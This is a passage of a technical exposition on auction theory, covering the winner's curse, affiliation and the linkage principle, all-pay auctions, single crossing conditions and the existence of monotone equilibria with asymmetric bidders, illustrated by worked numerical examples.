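Before the auction, a bidder with a signal of 0.6 expects the rival's signal to be 0.8, because T averages 0.3 given her signal and S₂ averages 0.5. She therefore estimates the object's value at 0.7. But she wins only if the rival's signal is below 0.6, and in those cases it averages 0.4, so the object is worth only 0.5 on average. If she bid 0.65 in a first-price auction, expecting a profit of 0.05, she would lose money. The equilibrium bid of 0.4 gives her an average profit of 0.1 when she wins, which happens 30% of the time.

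The rule v(x, x) already includes this correction. In the second-price auction she bids 0.6, less than her estimate of 0.7, because she bids as if the rival's signal were no better than hers. Milgrom and Weber cite petroleum engineers who blamed the winner's curse for oil companies' low profits on offshore tracts in the 1960s. That explanation assumes the companies made mistakes, since bidders who follow the equilibrium rules never expect to lose money.

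### Why affiliation breaks the revenue tie

The winner's curse does not cause the revenue difference between the two auctions. To see this, we can keep the two bidders and change one feature of the example at a time. The signals can be affiliated, as above, or independent and uniform on 0 to 1, and the value can be the average of the signals or the bidder's own signal.

| Signals | Value to a bidder | First-price bid | Second-price bid | First-price revenue | Second-price revenue |
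|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliated | Average of both signals | 2x/3 | x | 7/9 | 5/6 |
| Affiliated | Own signal | 2x/3 | x | 7/9 | 5/6 |
| Independent | Average of both signals | x/2 | x | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Independent | Own signal | x/2 | x | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With affiliated signals, the bids are the same in both cases because the formulas depend on values only through v(y, y), which equals y in each case. The revenues differ when signals are affiliated and are equal when signals are independent, even though bidders in the third row must correct for the winner's curse.

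Affiliation matters because it can make a winner's expected payment depend on her signal as well as her bid. In the first-price auction she pays her bid, whatever her signal. In the second-price auction she pays the rival's bid, which she expects to be higher if her own signal is higher. In the affiliated example, a bidder who wins the second-price auction with a bid of 1.5 pays about 0.90 on average if her signal is 1, and about 1.11 if it is 1.5.

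With affiliated signals, a second-price auction leaves less profit to bidders with high signals than a first-price auction does. Any bidder can imitate someone with a slightly lower signal, so in equilibrium she must earn at least as much as she would by imitating. In a first-price auction, the imitator pays exactly what the lower type pays. In a second-price auction, she expects to pay more than the lower type does for the same bid, because her rivals probably have higher signals. Imitation is therefore less attractive, and the seller can keep more of the value.

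The general result is the linkage principle. Suppose two auctions have increasing symmetric equilibria, the highest bidder wins, only the winner pays, and the lowest type expects to pay nothing in either. If a bidder's expected price, for a fixed bid, rises at least as steeply with her true signal in auction A as in auction B, then A's expected revenue is at least as high as B's. Milgrom and Weber prove the comparison between first-price and second-price auctions by following a winner's average payment as her signal rises, starting from the same level in both auctions. If the second-price payment were ever lower, the first-order conditions would make it rise at least as fast as the first-price payment, so it can never fall below it.

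### English auctions, disclosure and risk

An English auction adds another link when there are three or more bidders, because the remaining bidders can see when others drop out. Suppose three bidders value an object at the average of their three signals. While all three are active, a bidder with signal x stays in until the price reaches x, which is what the object would be worth if both rivals also had signals of x. If the first bidder drops out at 0.2, the others infer that his signal is 0.2, and each then stays in until the price reaches (0.2 + 2x)/3. With signals of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the final price is about 0.47. If the lowest signal were 0.4, it would be about 0.53. In a second-price auction, the lowest signal would not affect the price.

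Milgrom and Weber conclude that the English auction earns at least as much on average as the second-price auction, which earns at least as much as the first-price auction. They suggest that this may explain why an estimated 75% or more of the world's auctions use ascending bids.

The same reasoning favours disclosure. If the seller in the example knows T and announces it, each bidder can work out her own Sᵢ, and the Sᵢ are independent. First-price bids become T + Sᵢ/2, and revenue rises from 7/9 to 5/6. Second-price revenue remains 5/6. Milgrom and Weber prove that, in all three formats, the seller earns at least as much by always announcing what she knows as by hiding it, announcing only good news or adding noise. She may have to adjust any reserve price to the news, since otherwise bad news could drive bidders away.

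The ranking assumes that bidders care only about their average profit. A bidder who dislikes risk bids more in a first-price auction, accepting a smaller profit from winning in return for a lower chance of losing. Suppose two bidders have independent values uniform on [0,1] and each gets utility √m from a money gain of m. The first-price bid rises from v/2 to 2v/3, and revenue rises from 1/3 to 4/9. Second-price bids stay at v, so second-price revenue stays at 1/3. Affiliation favours the second-price auction and risk aversion favours the first-price auction, so there is no general ranking when both are present.

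### All-pay auctions

With independent private values, the equilibrium bid in an all-pay auction is the first-price bid multiplied by G(v), the probability of winning. Each type therefore expects to pay the same in both auctions, so expected revenue is also the same.

Affiliation makes the all-pay auction harder to solve. Krishna and Morgan (1997), in *An Analysis of the War of Attrition and the All-Pay Auction*, derive the candidate bidding rule b(x) = ∫ v(t, t)·g(t|t) dt, integrating over signals t up to x. They prove that it is an equilibrium if v(x, y)·g(y|x) increases with x for every y. A better signal makes the object worth more, but it also makes strong rivals more likely, so a given bid wins less often. The first effect has to outweigh the second because losers also pay their bids. A first-price auction doesn't need this condition, since losers pay nothing.

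Krishna and Morgan describe this as requiring that signals not be too affiliated. The requirement is easily met in one of their examples, where two bidders have private values with joint density (4/5)(1 + xy). A bidder with value 1 then thinks a rival value near 1 is twice as likely as one near 0. When the requirement holds, the all-pay auction earns at least as much as the first-price auction.

The example with S₁, S₂ and T fails the test. For signals up to 1, v(x, y)·g(y|x) equals (y + y²/x)/2 when y is below x, and this falls as x rises. The candidate rule is b(x) = x²/2, so a bidder with a signal of 0.6 would bid 0.18. She would win 30% of the time and get an object worth 0.5 on average, so her expected winnings would be 0.15, which is 0.03 less than her bid. She would do better to bid nothing. No other increasing rule satisfies the first-order condition, so the auction has no increasing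 symmetric equilibrium. In any symmetric equilibrium, some bidders with higher signals must at least sometimes bid less than bidders with lower ones.

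## How single crossing makes higher types bid higher

With symmetric bidders, one can guess that bids increase with type, derive a formula for the bidding rule and check it. There is rarely such a formula when bidders are asymmetric, so it helps to know in advance that each bidder's best bid rises with her type. Single crossing guarantees this, by a general theorem about optimal choices.

### The choice theorem

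Suppose a person of type θ chooses a number x from a feasible set S to maximise h(x, θ). In *Monotone Comparative Statics*, Milgrom and Shannon (1994) showed that the best choices rise with θ for every feasible set S if and only if h satisfies single crossing in x and θ.

A type may have several best choices. We say that best choices rise with type if, for any best choice of a lower type and any best choice of a higher type, the larger of the two is a best choice for the higher type and the smaller is a best choice for the lower type.

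For the proof, let x be best for the lower type and x′ best for the higher type. If x is no larger than x′, there is nothing to show. Suppose x is larger. The lower type weakly prefers x to x′, so by single crossing the higher type does too, and x is also best for her. The lower type must be indifferent between the two, because if she strictly preferred x, the higher type would too, and x′ would not be best for her. Both numbers are therefore best for both types. Conversely, if single crossing fails for some pair of numbers, the best choices fall as the type rises when S contains only those two.

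Single crossing is necessary if higher types are to bid at least as high as lower types for every feasible set of bids, but it may not be necessary for a particular set. Suppose that bids of 1, 2 and 3 give a low type payoffs of 0, 1 and 5, and a high type payoffs of 1, 0 and 5. Both choose 3, although single crossing fails between 1 and 2. If the seller ruled out 3, the low type would bid 2 and the high type 1. When bidders may choose any amount between 0 and 1, the feasible set has no gaps, and a weaker condition is enough. *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order*, by Quah and Strulovici, calls this condition the interval dominance order. It compares a higher choice with a lower one only if the low type likes the higher choice at least as much as everything in between.

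Under single crossing, a bidder who always chooses the highest of her best bids never bids less as her type rises. Other ways of choosing among best bids can produce a bidding rule that falls. For example, if 0.2 and 0.3 are both best bids for two types, the lower type may bid 0.3 and the higher type 0.2.

### Choices with several parts

When a choice has several parts, such as bids on two objects, single crossing is not enough to make higher types choose more of every part. Suppose a buyer needs one house and can buy either of two for a price of 1 each. A poorer buyer values house A at 2 and house B at 2.5. A richer buyer values them at 4 and 3.5. The poorer buyer chooses B and the richer buyer chooses A, so demand for B falls as the buyer gets richer, even though the richer buyer values both houses more.

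| Purchase | Poorer buyer's payoff | Richer buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 3 |
| B only | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Both | 0.5 | 2 |

Whenever the poorer buyer wants to add a house to her purchase, the richer buyer does too, so single crossing holds. But the poorer buyer chooses B and the richer buyer chooses A, so demand for B falls as the type rises.

The missing property is quasi-supermodularity. For any two choices x and y, if x is at least as good as x ∧ y, then x ∨ y must be at least as good as y, and the same must hold for strict preference. Roughly, if raising some parts of a choice is beneficial when the other parts are low, it must still be beneficial when they are high. The property fails here because buying A benefits someone who has no house but not someone who has B. It always holds when choices are single numbers, because one of x and y is then the maximum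 and the other the minimum.

Shannon and Milgrom's theorem for choices with several parts requires both properties. Amir and Rietzke (2025) show in *A Comment on “Monotone Comparative Statics”* that when only two decision makers are compared, neither one's payoff has to be quasi-supermodular if a suitable quasi-supermodular function lies between the two payoff functions.

### Best bids rise with value

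A first-price bidder's expected payoff, (v − b) · P(b), where P(b) is the chance that b wins, has increasing differences when her value is private and independent of the others'. By the choice theorem, her best bid therefore rises with her value. A comparison of ratios gives the same result and also covers some bidders who like risk. Take a higher bid b′ and a lower bid b, both below v. The ratio of their payoffs is

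[(v − b′)/(v − b)] · [P(b′)/P(b)].

Only the first factor depends on v, and it rises with v. If a bidder with value 0.5 raises her bid from 0.2 to 0.3, she keeps two thirds of her profit from winning, while a bidder with value 0.8 keeps five sixths of hers. Therefore, if the ratio is at least 1 for one type, it is at least 1 for every higher type, which is single crossing.

A positive function whose ratios behave like this is log-supermodular, meaning that its logarithm has increasing differences. Here ln(v − b) has increasing differences, and adding ln P(b) does not change that. The argument holds for any P. Suppose bids of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 win with probabilities 0.3, 0.35 and 0.8. Bidders with values between 0.1 and 0.42 should bid 0.1 and those with higher values should bid 0.3, so the best bid skips 0.2 but never falls as the value rises.

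If a bidder gets utility u(m) from a gain of m and 0 from losing, her expected payoff from bidding b is u(v − b) · P(b), where v is her value and P(b) is her probability of winning. This payoff is log-supermodular in v and b, whatever her opponents do, exactly when ln u is concave, which is Athey's condition. Every risk-averse bidder meets this condition, because the logarithm of a positive concave function is concave.

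A bidder who likes risk enough can bid less when her value is higher. Suppose she needs a profit of 0.3 to pay a debt, and profits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 give her utilities of 1, 2 and 10. A bid of 0.1 wins 40% of the time and a bid of 0.2 wins 90% of the time. If her value is 0.3, her expected utility is 0.8 from the lower bid and 0.9 from the higher, so she bids 0.2. If her value is 0.4, her expected utility is 4 from the lower bid and 1.8 from the higher, so she bids 0.1.

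In an all-pay auction, losers pay too, so the ratio argument no longer works. Athey instead assumes that u itself is concave. A higher bid leaves a winner poorer, and because u is concave, she gains more utility from any extra value in the object.

### Why averaging can break single crossing

In these examples, a bidder's type affected her payoff only through v, and her chance of winning with a given bid was the same for every type. More generally, her gain from raising her bid depends on her opponents' types. The average of this gain over their types can fail single crossing even if the gain satisfies it for each fixed set of opponents' types, like the sum in the earlier sine example.

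Suppose the opponent is in one of two equally likely states, and consider a bidder's gain from raising her bid:

| | Low type | High type |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in state 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Gain in state 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | −2 |

Single crossing holds in each state, because the gain from raising the bid has the same sign for both types. But on average, the low type gains from raising her bid and the high type loses.

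In their paper on aggregation, Quah and Strulovici give the exact condition that rules this out, which they call signed-ratio monotonicity. Wherever one state brings a loss and the other a gain, the ratio of the loss to the gain must not rise with the type. In the table the ratio rises from 1/2 to 3. If the high type's gain in state 2 were 7 instead of 1, the ratio would fall to 3/7, and averaging would preserve single crossing even though the high type's loss in state 1 is three times the low type's.

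The condition is sufficient because, if the low type gains on average, the weight on the good state must be large enough for her gain there to offset her loss in the bad state. If the high type's loss is no larger relative to her gain, the same weight offsets her loss too. The condition is also necessary. If the ratio of loss to gain is higher for the high type, some weights leave the low type exactly indifferent, and with those weights the high type strictly loses.

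For more than two states, it is enough to check every pair of states. Suppose the low type's gains in three states are 1, −2 and 3. The gain of 1 cancels half of the loss, and a third of the gain of 3 cancels the other half, leaving a gain of 2. Each cancelling pair stays at zero or above for higher types, and so does the sum. Choi and Smith (2017) point out that the condition is equivalent to total positivity of order two, which the mathematician Samuel Karlin had studied decades earlier.

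### Affiliation and monotone opponents

A bidder's type can affect the average through her payoff in each state and through her beliefs about which state is likely. In the table above, it affects only payoffs. If it affects only beliefs, averaging preserves single crossing when higher types consider higher states relatively more likely. *Uncertainty, Single Crossing Property, and Stochastic Choice Data* (Bhatt, 2025) treats this case as the standard model of a decision maker with a private signal.

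When the type affects both, affiliation alone does not guarantee single crossing. The two states in the table are equally likely for both types, so state and type are independent and therefore affiliated, but single crossing fails. Quah and Strulovici show that affiliation is sufficient if the gain from a higher action rises with the player's own type and with everyone else's.

A first-price auction does not meet that requirement. As the rival gets stronger, the gain from bidding higher is first negative, then positive, then zero. Against a weak rival, the lower bid would also have won, so the higher bid only raises the price the bidder pays. Against a somewhat stronger rival, the higher bid turns a loss into a win, and against a very strong rival, both bids lose.

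Log-supermodularity solves the problem for affiliated private values. The payoff is the profit from winning, v − b, times 1 if b beats all rival bids and 0 if not, averaged over the rivals' types. Athey uses three facts:

- The win-or-lose factor is log-supermodular in all the bids. If the rivals never bid less when their types are higher, it is also log-supermodular in the bidder's bid and the rivals' types.
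- The density of affiliated types is log-supermodular, and so is the product of log-supermodular functions.
- Averaging over some of the variables preserves log-supermodularity.

The expected payoff is therefore log-supermodular in the bidder's own bid and type, which implies single crossing.

The opponents' bidding rules have to be monotone. In the two-type example from the start, a high type thinks her rival is high with probability about 73%, and a low type thinks so with probability about 33%. Suppose the low type's value is 0.6 and the high type's is 0.7. One type of rival bids 0.1 and the other bids 0.3, and the bidder can bid slightly more than either amount.

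| Rival's rule | Bidder's value | Payoff from bidding about 0.1 | Payoff from bidding about 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low type bids 0.1, high type 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Low type bids 0.1, high type 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Low type bids 0.3, high type 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Low type bids 0.3, high type 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

The bidder's best bids rise or fall with her type depending on whether the rival's bids rise or fall with his.

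In an all-pay auction, affiliation can break single crossing even if the rival's bidding rule is increasing. If the rival's lower bid were 0.25, a low type who matched it would win 67% of the time and earn 0.67 × 0.6 − 0.25 ≈ 0.15 on average. A high type would win only 27% of the time and earn 0.27 × 0.7 − 0.25 ≈ −0.06. Only the low type would therefore prefer this bid to staying out.

The argument also fails when several units are for sale. With two units and two rivals, a bidder who wants one unit wins if either rival is weak and loses only if both are strong. This win-or-lose factor is not log-supermodular, so Athey assumes independent types for this case.

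In games of strategic complementarities, a higher action by one player makes the others want to raise theirs. Van Zandt and Vives, in *Monotone Equilibria in Bayesian Games of Strategic Complementarities*, prove that such games have a greatest and a least equilibrium, both monotone, if types are affiliated and payoffs have increasing differences in a player's own action and all the types. Auctions fall outside this class because a rival's higher bid may make a bidder give up instead of bidding more.

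### Single crossing over all lotteries

Each bid is a lottery over winning and paying. If a utility function satisfies single crossing for every pair of lotteries, we don't have to check each auction separately. Kartik, Lee and Rappoport (2024), in *Single-Crossing Differences in Convex Environments*, identify the utility functions with this property. Their version of single crossing does not assume an order on the choices. It requires only that, for any two options, the sign of the utility difference move in one direction as the type rises.

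Single crossing over sure outcomes does not guarantee single crossing over lotteries. In an example by Kartik and colleagues, types θ run from −1 to 1. Outcomes 0 and 2 are worth 0 and 2 to everyone, and outcome 1 is worth θ² + 1/2. All types rank the three outcomes in the same order. But a coin toss between outcomes 0 and 2 is worth 1 to everyone, so types near −1 and 1 prefer outcome 1, types near 0 prefer the coin toss, and the preference switches twice as θ rises.

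The property holds over all lotteries if and only if utility has the form

u(a, θ) = g₁(a)f₁(θ) + g₂(a)f₂(θ) + h(θ),

where f₁ and f₂ each change sign at most once and satisfy a ratio condition. If both are positive, the condition is that f₁/f₂ move in one direction as θ rises. This is stricter than signed-ratio monotonicity, because comparing two lotteries means subtracting one from the other, so the weights can be negative. When there are a lowest and a highest type, the form has a simple interpretation. After rescaling, each type's utility is a weighted average of the utilities of those two types, and the weight on the highest type rises with θ.

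A risk-neutral bidder with a private value v has utility vq − t, where q is 1 if she wins and 0 if not, and t is her payment. This fits the form, with f₁ = v and f₂ = 1. Her preferences over lotteries depend only on her chance of winning and her expected payment, even if the seller chooses the price at random.

Few other utility functions satisfy the condition. One that does is −e^(−r(vq − t)) with r positive, which has constant absolute risk aversion, because it is a term in v and q multiplied by a term in t. A bidder whose utility from a gain of m is √m fails the condition. She still bids more in a first-price auction when her value is higher, because the auction offers only lotteries in which her bid fixes the price she pays if she wins, and these are a small part of all possible lotteries. The theorem also assumes that all types face the same lotteries, but when bidders' types are correlated,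 the same bid is a different lottery for each type.

### When types are nearly independent

Athey's condition covers only a bidder's response to opponents who use monotone strategies, so it does not rule out equilibria in which opponents use other strategies. Mason and Valentinyi (2007), in *The Existence and Uniqueness of Monotone Pure Strategy Equilibrium in Bayesian Games*, rule these out with a stronger assumption. They require that, whatever the opponents do, the gain from a higher action rises with a player's own type at a rate of at least φ₁ per unit of type and action, so every best response is monotone.

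They also assume that a change in the opponents' rules affects the gain by at most φ₂ per unit of change. If φ₂ is less than φ₁, the game has exactly one equilibrium, and it is monotone.

For example, suppose two firms each decide whether to enter a market. Their types are independent and uniform on 0 to 1, and a firm of type t gains t − 0.4 if it enters alone and t − 0.9 if both enter. If a firm's rival enters whenever its type is at least c, the rival enters with probability 1 − c, and the firm should enter if its own type is at least 0.9 − 0.5c. Changing c by 0.1 therefore changes the firm's threshold by 0.05. If one firm starts with a threshold of 0 and the firms take turns responding to each other, their thresholds are 0.9, 0.45, 0.675, 0.5625 and so on, approaching 0.6. The only equilibrium is for both firms to use a threshold of 0.6.

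Now suppose that a firm gains t + 0.25 from entering alone, but its payoff falls by 1.5 if the other firm enters too. If the rival's threshold is c, the firm's best threshold is 1.25 − 1.5c, or the nearest endpoint if this lies outside 0 to 1. There is an equilibrium in which both firms use a threshold of 0.5, but there are also equilibria in which one firm always enters and the other stays out. The types are still independent, but the rival's entry changes a firm's payoff by more than the firm's own type can.

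For payoffs without jumps, Mason and Valentinyi give a sufficient condition in terms of the game itself:

δ > ιω + νκ.

Here δ is the least rate at which a player's own type raises the gain from a higher action, and ω is the largest size of that gain. The rate at which a player's beliefs about the others change with her type is ι, which is zero when types are independent. The bound ν is the largest density of any opponent's type, and κ is the most that opponents' actions can change the gain. Strong correlation raises ι and can make a high type prefer a lower action because of what she believes about her rivals. The condition allows mild negative correlation, which affiliation excludes.

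Auctions violate the condition because a tiny change in a rival's bid can turn a win into a loss, so no finite κ exists. For auctions, Mason and Valentinyi therefore consider only bidding rules whose slopes lie between 1/K and K, for some K of at least 1. Their uniqueness condition then becomes

ην₀/K > τK + (K + ω)ν₁,

where η and ω measure how fast the profit from winning changes with the type and the bid, ν₀ and ν₁ are the lowest and highest densities of the rivals' types, and τ measures how fast beliefs change. For a risk-neutral first-price bidder whose type is her value, η and ω both equal 1. The left-hand side is then at most ν₀ and the right-hand side at least 2ν₁, so the condition fails for every K, even when types are independent.

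## Existence of monotone equilibria when bidders differ

Deriving the bidding rule also proves that an equilibrium exists when bidders are symmetric, but existence needs a separate proof when they differ, because the differential equations that describe an equilibrium are useful only if one exists. Athey proved existence for games in which expected payoffs satisfy single crossing whenever opponents use monotone strategies. Her theorem also requires that types have a joint density, so that no single type has positive probability. It allows bidders to differ in their value distributions, their attitudes to risk and the reserve prices they face.

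### Bidding rules as lists of jump points

If bidders can make only finitely many bids, a monotone strategy is a step function, and we can describe it by listing the types at which the bid rises. Suppose the possible bids are 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The list (0.3, 0.7) then means that types below 0.3 bid 0, types between 0.3 and 0.7 bid 0.1, and higher types bid 0.2. The list (0.3, 0.3) means that the bid jumps from 0 to 0.2 at type 0.3. The list doesn't specify the bid of a type exactly at a jump, but this doesn't matter because such a type has probability zero.

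Finding an equilibrium now means finding a few numbers instead of whole functions. Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction may bid only 0 or 0.5, and a coin toss breaks ties. Bidder 1's value is uniform between 0 and 1, bidder 2's is uniform between 0 and 2, and the values are independent. If the rival bids 0 with probability p, a bidder with value v expects pv/2 from bidding 0 and (v − 0.5)(1 + p)/2 from bidding 0.5. She should switch to the higher bid at v = 0.5(1 + p). If the jump points are x₁ and x₂, bidder 1 bids 0 with probability x₁ and bidder 2 does so with probability x₂/2, so

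x₁ = 0.5(1 + x₂/2) and x₂ = 0.5(1 + x₁).

The solution is x₁ = 5/7 and x₂ = 6/7.

A bidder may have many best replies, so each combination of the opponents' lists leads to a set of lists. Athey applies Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to this situation. The theorem mainly requires each set to be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two best replies is also a best reply.

With two possible bids, convexity follows from indifference. If it is optimal to switch at 0.4 and also at 0.6, all types in between must be indifferent, so switching at 0.5 is optimal too. With three bids, the average may assign a type a bid that neither list assigns to her. The average of (0.2, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.9) is (0.55, 0.85), which assigns type 0.82 the middle bid, while the first list assigns her the highest bid and the second the lowest. Single crossing guarantees that the middle bid is also optimal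 for her. By the first list, the middle bid is a best bid for type 0.5, and by the second, the lowest bid is a best bid for type 0.82. The choice theorem then implies that the larger of these two bids, the middle one, is a best bid for the higher type.

### From a grid to all bids

To allow every bid in a range, Athey solves the game on finer and finer grids of bids, with steps of a tenth, a hundredth and so on. Each grid has a monotone equilibrium. By Helly's selection theorem, any sequence of bounded increasing functions has a subsequence that converges to an increasing function, so a subsequence of these equilibria converges. Bidding rules that are not monotone may have no convergent subsequence. For example, rules that alternate between bids of 0 and 1 over ever narrower ranges of types have none.

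If payoffs vary continuously with bids, the limit is an equilibrium. On each grid, every type's bid earns at least as much as any other bid on the grid, and this remains true in the limit.

Auction payoffs are not continuous in bids. On every grid, bidder 1 might bid one step more than bidder 2 and always win, but in the limit, as the grid becomes finer, their bids are equal and she wins only half the time. Athey cites an example by Richard Fullerton and Preston McAfee in which an equilibrium exists for every finite set of bids but not when bids are continuous.

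Athey therefore shows that such ties cannot arise. Suppose that, in the limit, a range of bidder 1's types and a range of bidder 2's types all bid 0.5. On a fine enough grid, almost all of these types must bid within a small distance d of 0.5. One of these bidder 2 types could then raise her bid by about 2d and beat nearly all of these bidder 1 types. This would cost her almost nothing and raise her chance of winning by an amount that does not shrink with d, so the original bidding rules were not an equilibrium on that grid.

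The argument works only if she wants to win at that price, which could fail for two reasons:

- When values are interdependent, the extra wins might be bad news about the object. Athey assumes that the expected gain from winning does not fall if the bidder wins with a higher bid. Milgrom and Weber had proved this for first-price auctions with affiliated signals.
- Someone whose bid never wins may not want to win at that price. On each grid, some of bidder 1's types might safely bid one step below bidder 2, and in the limit they would tie with him and sometimes win. Athey therefore first requires a small share of each bidder's lowest types to stay out of the auction. Every bid then wins occasionally, so no one makes a bid that loses money on average. She then lets the share shrink to zero.

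Athey checks that her conditions hold in the following auctions, all with unequal bidders:

| Auction | Information | Attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|
| First-price | Affiliated private values | May like risk if log utility is concave |
| First-price | Independent signals, interdependent values | Risk-neutral, for example |
| First-price | One common value, signals with independent errors | Neutral or averse |
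| First-price, two bidders only | Affiliated signals, interdependent values | Neutral or averse |
| Several units, one per bidder, winners pay their bids | Independent private values | May like risk if log utility is concave |
| All-pay | Independent private values | Neutral or averse |
| All-pay | Independent signals, interdependent values | Risk-neutral, for example |

Unlike earlier proofs for first-price auctions with independent private values, Athey's theorem does not require all bidders to have the same range of possible values or face the same reserve price. This matters for applications such as auctions of offshore oil leases, which have reserve prices and bidders who differ.

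### Three or more unequal bidders

The table does not cover first-price auctions with three or more unequal bidders whose signals are affiliated and whose values are interdependent. Reny and Zamir showed that single crossing fails in these auctions only if a bid ties for the win with positive probability or if the bids lose money on average.

Their examples of the two failures have the same information structure. A signal is high if it is above 1/2 and low otherwise. Bidder 2's signal is high with probability 1/2 whatever the others' signals are. Bidder 3's signal is high with probability 1/2 if bidder 1's is low, and with probability 2/3 if bidder 1's is high.

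In the example with ties, the object is worth 336 to bidder 1 if bidder 2's signal is high and nothing otherwise. Bidders 2 and 3 each bid 120 with a high signal and 0 with a low one. Bidder 1 could bid 167, which always wins and earns 168 − 167 = 1 on average. She could also bid 120, which ties with any rival whose signal is high:

| Bidder 3's signal | Bidder 2's signal | Chance that 120 wins | Profit if it wins | Average profit |
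|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 1 | −120 | −120 |
| Low | High | 1/2 | 216 | 108 |
| High | Low | 1/2 | −120 | −60 |
| High | High | 1/3 | 216 | 72 |

A bid of 120 therefore earns −6 on average if bidder 3's signal is low and 6 if it is high. When bidder 1's own signal is low, the two cases are equally likely, so the bid earns 0 on average and she prefers 167. When her signal is high, the bid earns 2 on average and she prefers 120. A better signal lowers her bid because it means she is more likely to tie with bidder 3, which helps her avoid winning a worthless object.

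In the other example, bidders 2 and 3 bid less than 5 with low signals and between 5 and 6 with high ones. The object is worth 1 to bidder 1 if both rivals' signals are low, 2 if only bidder 3's is high, 8 if only bidder 2's is high, and 9 if both are high. With a low signal, she expects to lose exactly 1 whether she bids 5 or 6. With a high signal, she expects to lose 0.67 by bidding 5 and 0.83 by bidding 6. Single crossing fails because the higher signal makes her prefer the lower bid, but she would do better not to bid at all.

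If neither problem occurs, single crossing holds. To prove it, Reny and Zamir compare a high bid with a low one and divide the cases in which the high bid wins according to which rivals would have beaten the low bid. If none would have, the high bid only raises the price. Otherwise, it wins the bidder an object she would have lost. The difference in profit may drop as a rival's signal rises from the first kind of case to the second, because the object may be worth less than her bid. But if the low bid makes money on average, the average difference is higher in the second kind of case. Because of affiliation, a better signal of her own makes those cases more likely, so it favours the high bid. If the low bid would lose money for the higher type, she prefers the high bid, because a high bid that was profitable for the lower type is profitable for her too.

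Reny and Zamir then choose grids on which neither problem can arise. No two bidders have a possible bid in common, so they cannot tie for the win. For example, bidder 1 might be able to bid 0.10 or 0.20, and bidder 2 0.11 or 0.21. Each bidder can also stay out, so a best reply never loses money on average. Athey's argument with jump points then works on each grid.

Ties might still appear in the limit. Reny and Zamir rule them out using the usual tie-breaking rule, which gives all tied bidders an equal chance of winning. A bidder then wins a tie less often when more rivals have tied with her, which tends to happen when their signals are good and the object is valuable. If she raises her bid slightly, she also wins in those cases, so raising it is profitable on average whenever winning at the tied price is profitable on average.

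Other tie-breaking rules may not have this property. Suppose an object's value to each of two bidders is the other's signal, the signals are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and ties go to the bidder with the higher value. Then it is an equilibrium for both to always bid 1/2. A bidder with signal 0.4 wins only when her rival's signal is above 0.4, so the object is worth 0.7 on average when she wins. If she bid more, she would always win, and the object would be worth only 0.5 on average.

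### Second-price auctions and two-part signals

Reny and Zamir's theorem requires a winner's payment to depend only on her own bid, so it does not cover second-price auctions. In their counterexample, bidder 1's value is s₁ + s₂, and bidders 2 and 3 bid their private values, s₂ and s₃. The signal s₂ is independent of the others and equals, say, 0 with probability 0.8 and 4 otherwise. The other two signals are perfectly correlated, with either s₁ = 1 and s₃ = 0, or s₁ = 2 and s₃ = 3.

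If s₁ = 1, bidder 1 wants to win whatever s₂ is. She pays 0 for an object worth 1, or 4 for an object worth 5, so she bids more than 4. If s₁ = 2, then with probability 0.8 she would pay 3 for an object worth 2, and otherwise she would pay 4 for an object worth 6. Winning in both cases would lose her 0.4 on average, and winning only when s₂ = 0 would be worse, so she bids less than 3. She bids less with the better signal because the price is then higher when s₂ = 0.

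The theorem also assumes that each signal is a single number. In another of Reny and Zamir's examples, bidder 1's value is 6 or 0, and she also observes a public signal Y, which is 0 or 1. Bidders 2 and 3 have the same value and both know it, so competition forces both to bid it. If Y = 0, their value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. If Y = 1, values in the upper range become 7. If bidder 1's value is 6 and Y = 0, she bids 3, which always wins and earns 3, while a bid of 1 would earn 2.5. When Y = 1, she can't profitably beat a bid of 7, so bids of 1 and 3 both win half the time and she bids 1. In every equilibrium, her bid falls from 3 to 1 as Y rises. Some of the signals in the example are discrete or perfectly correlated, and Reny and Zamir only conjecture that similar examples with smooth distributions behave the same way.

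### Selling several units

A bidder who wants several units submits a bid for each and may value each differently. In 2003, David McAdams extended Athey's theorem to bids and types with several parts. He uses the two conditions from the choice theorem, single crossing and quasi-supermodularity. A strategy is then monotone if no part of the bid falls when every part of the type rises or stays the same.

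McAdams's main application is the uniform-price auction, where every winner pays the same price per unit, such as the highest losing bid. Suppose there are two units, your only rival bids 2 for one unit, and you bid 5 for one unit and 1 for another. You win one unit at a price of 1. If you instead bid 3 for each, you win both at a price of 2. Taking the higher bid for each unit gives (5, 3), which wins both at 2, and taking the lower gives (3, 1), which wins one at 1, so the two outcomes are the same as before. He proved that the outcomes always match in this way, so quasi-supermodularity holds. With independent types and risk-neutral bidders, single crossing holds too, and a monotone equilibrium exists.

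*Simultaneous Auctions for Complementary Goods* (Shin, 2013) proves the same for two bidders in two simultaneous first-price auctions. Owning both objects is worth at least as much as the sum of their separate values. A higher bid for one object is therefore more attractive if the bidder is likely to win the other, which gives quasi-supermodularity. The house buyer in the last section was in the opposite situation, needing only one house.

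McAdams (2007) gave two examples of uniform-price auctions in which every equilibrium without weakly dominated bids is non-monotone. A bid is weakly dominated if another choice does at least as well whatever the other bidders do, and sometimes better. *Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection* (He, Sun and Xu, 2026) adapts one of these examples. Two risk-neutral bidders compete for two units and bid whole numbers. Bidder 1 values each unit at t₁, while bidder 2 wants only one unit and values it at t₂. Half the time, t₁ is between 2 and 3 and t₂ is between 0 and 1. Otherwise, t₁ is between 3 and 4 and t₂ is between 4 and 5.

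If bidder 1's value is 2.5, her rival is weak, and she can win both units for at most 1 each. This earns her at least 3, compared with 2.5 from winning one unit for free, so she bids for both. If her value is 3.5, her rival will bid at least 4, so she cannot win both units at a profit. Her second bid would only set the price of the first unit, so she lowers that bid to 0.

### Risk aversion and a different order on types

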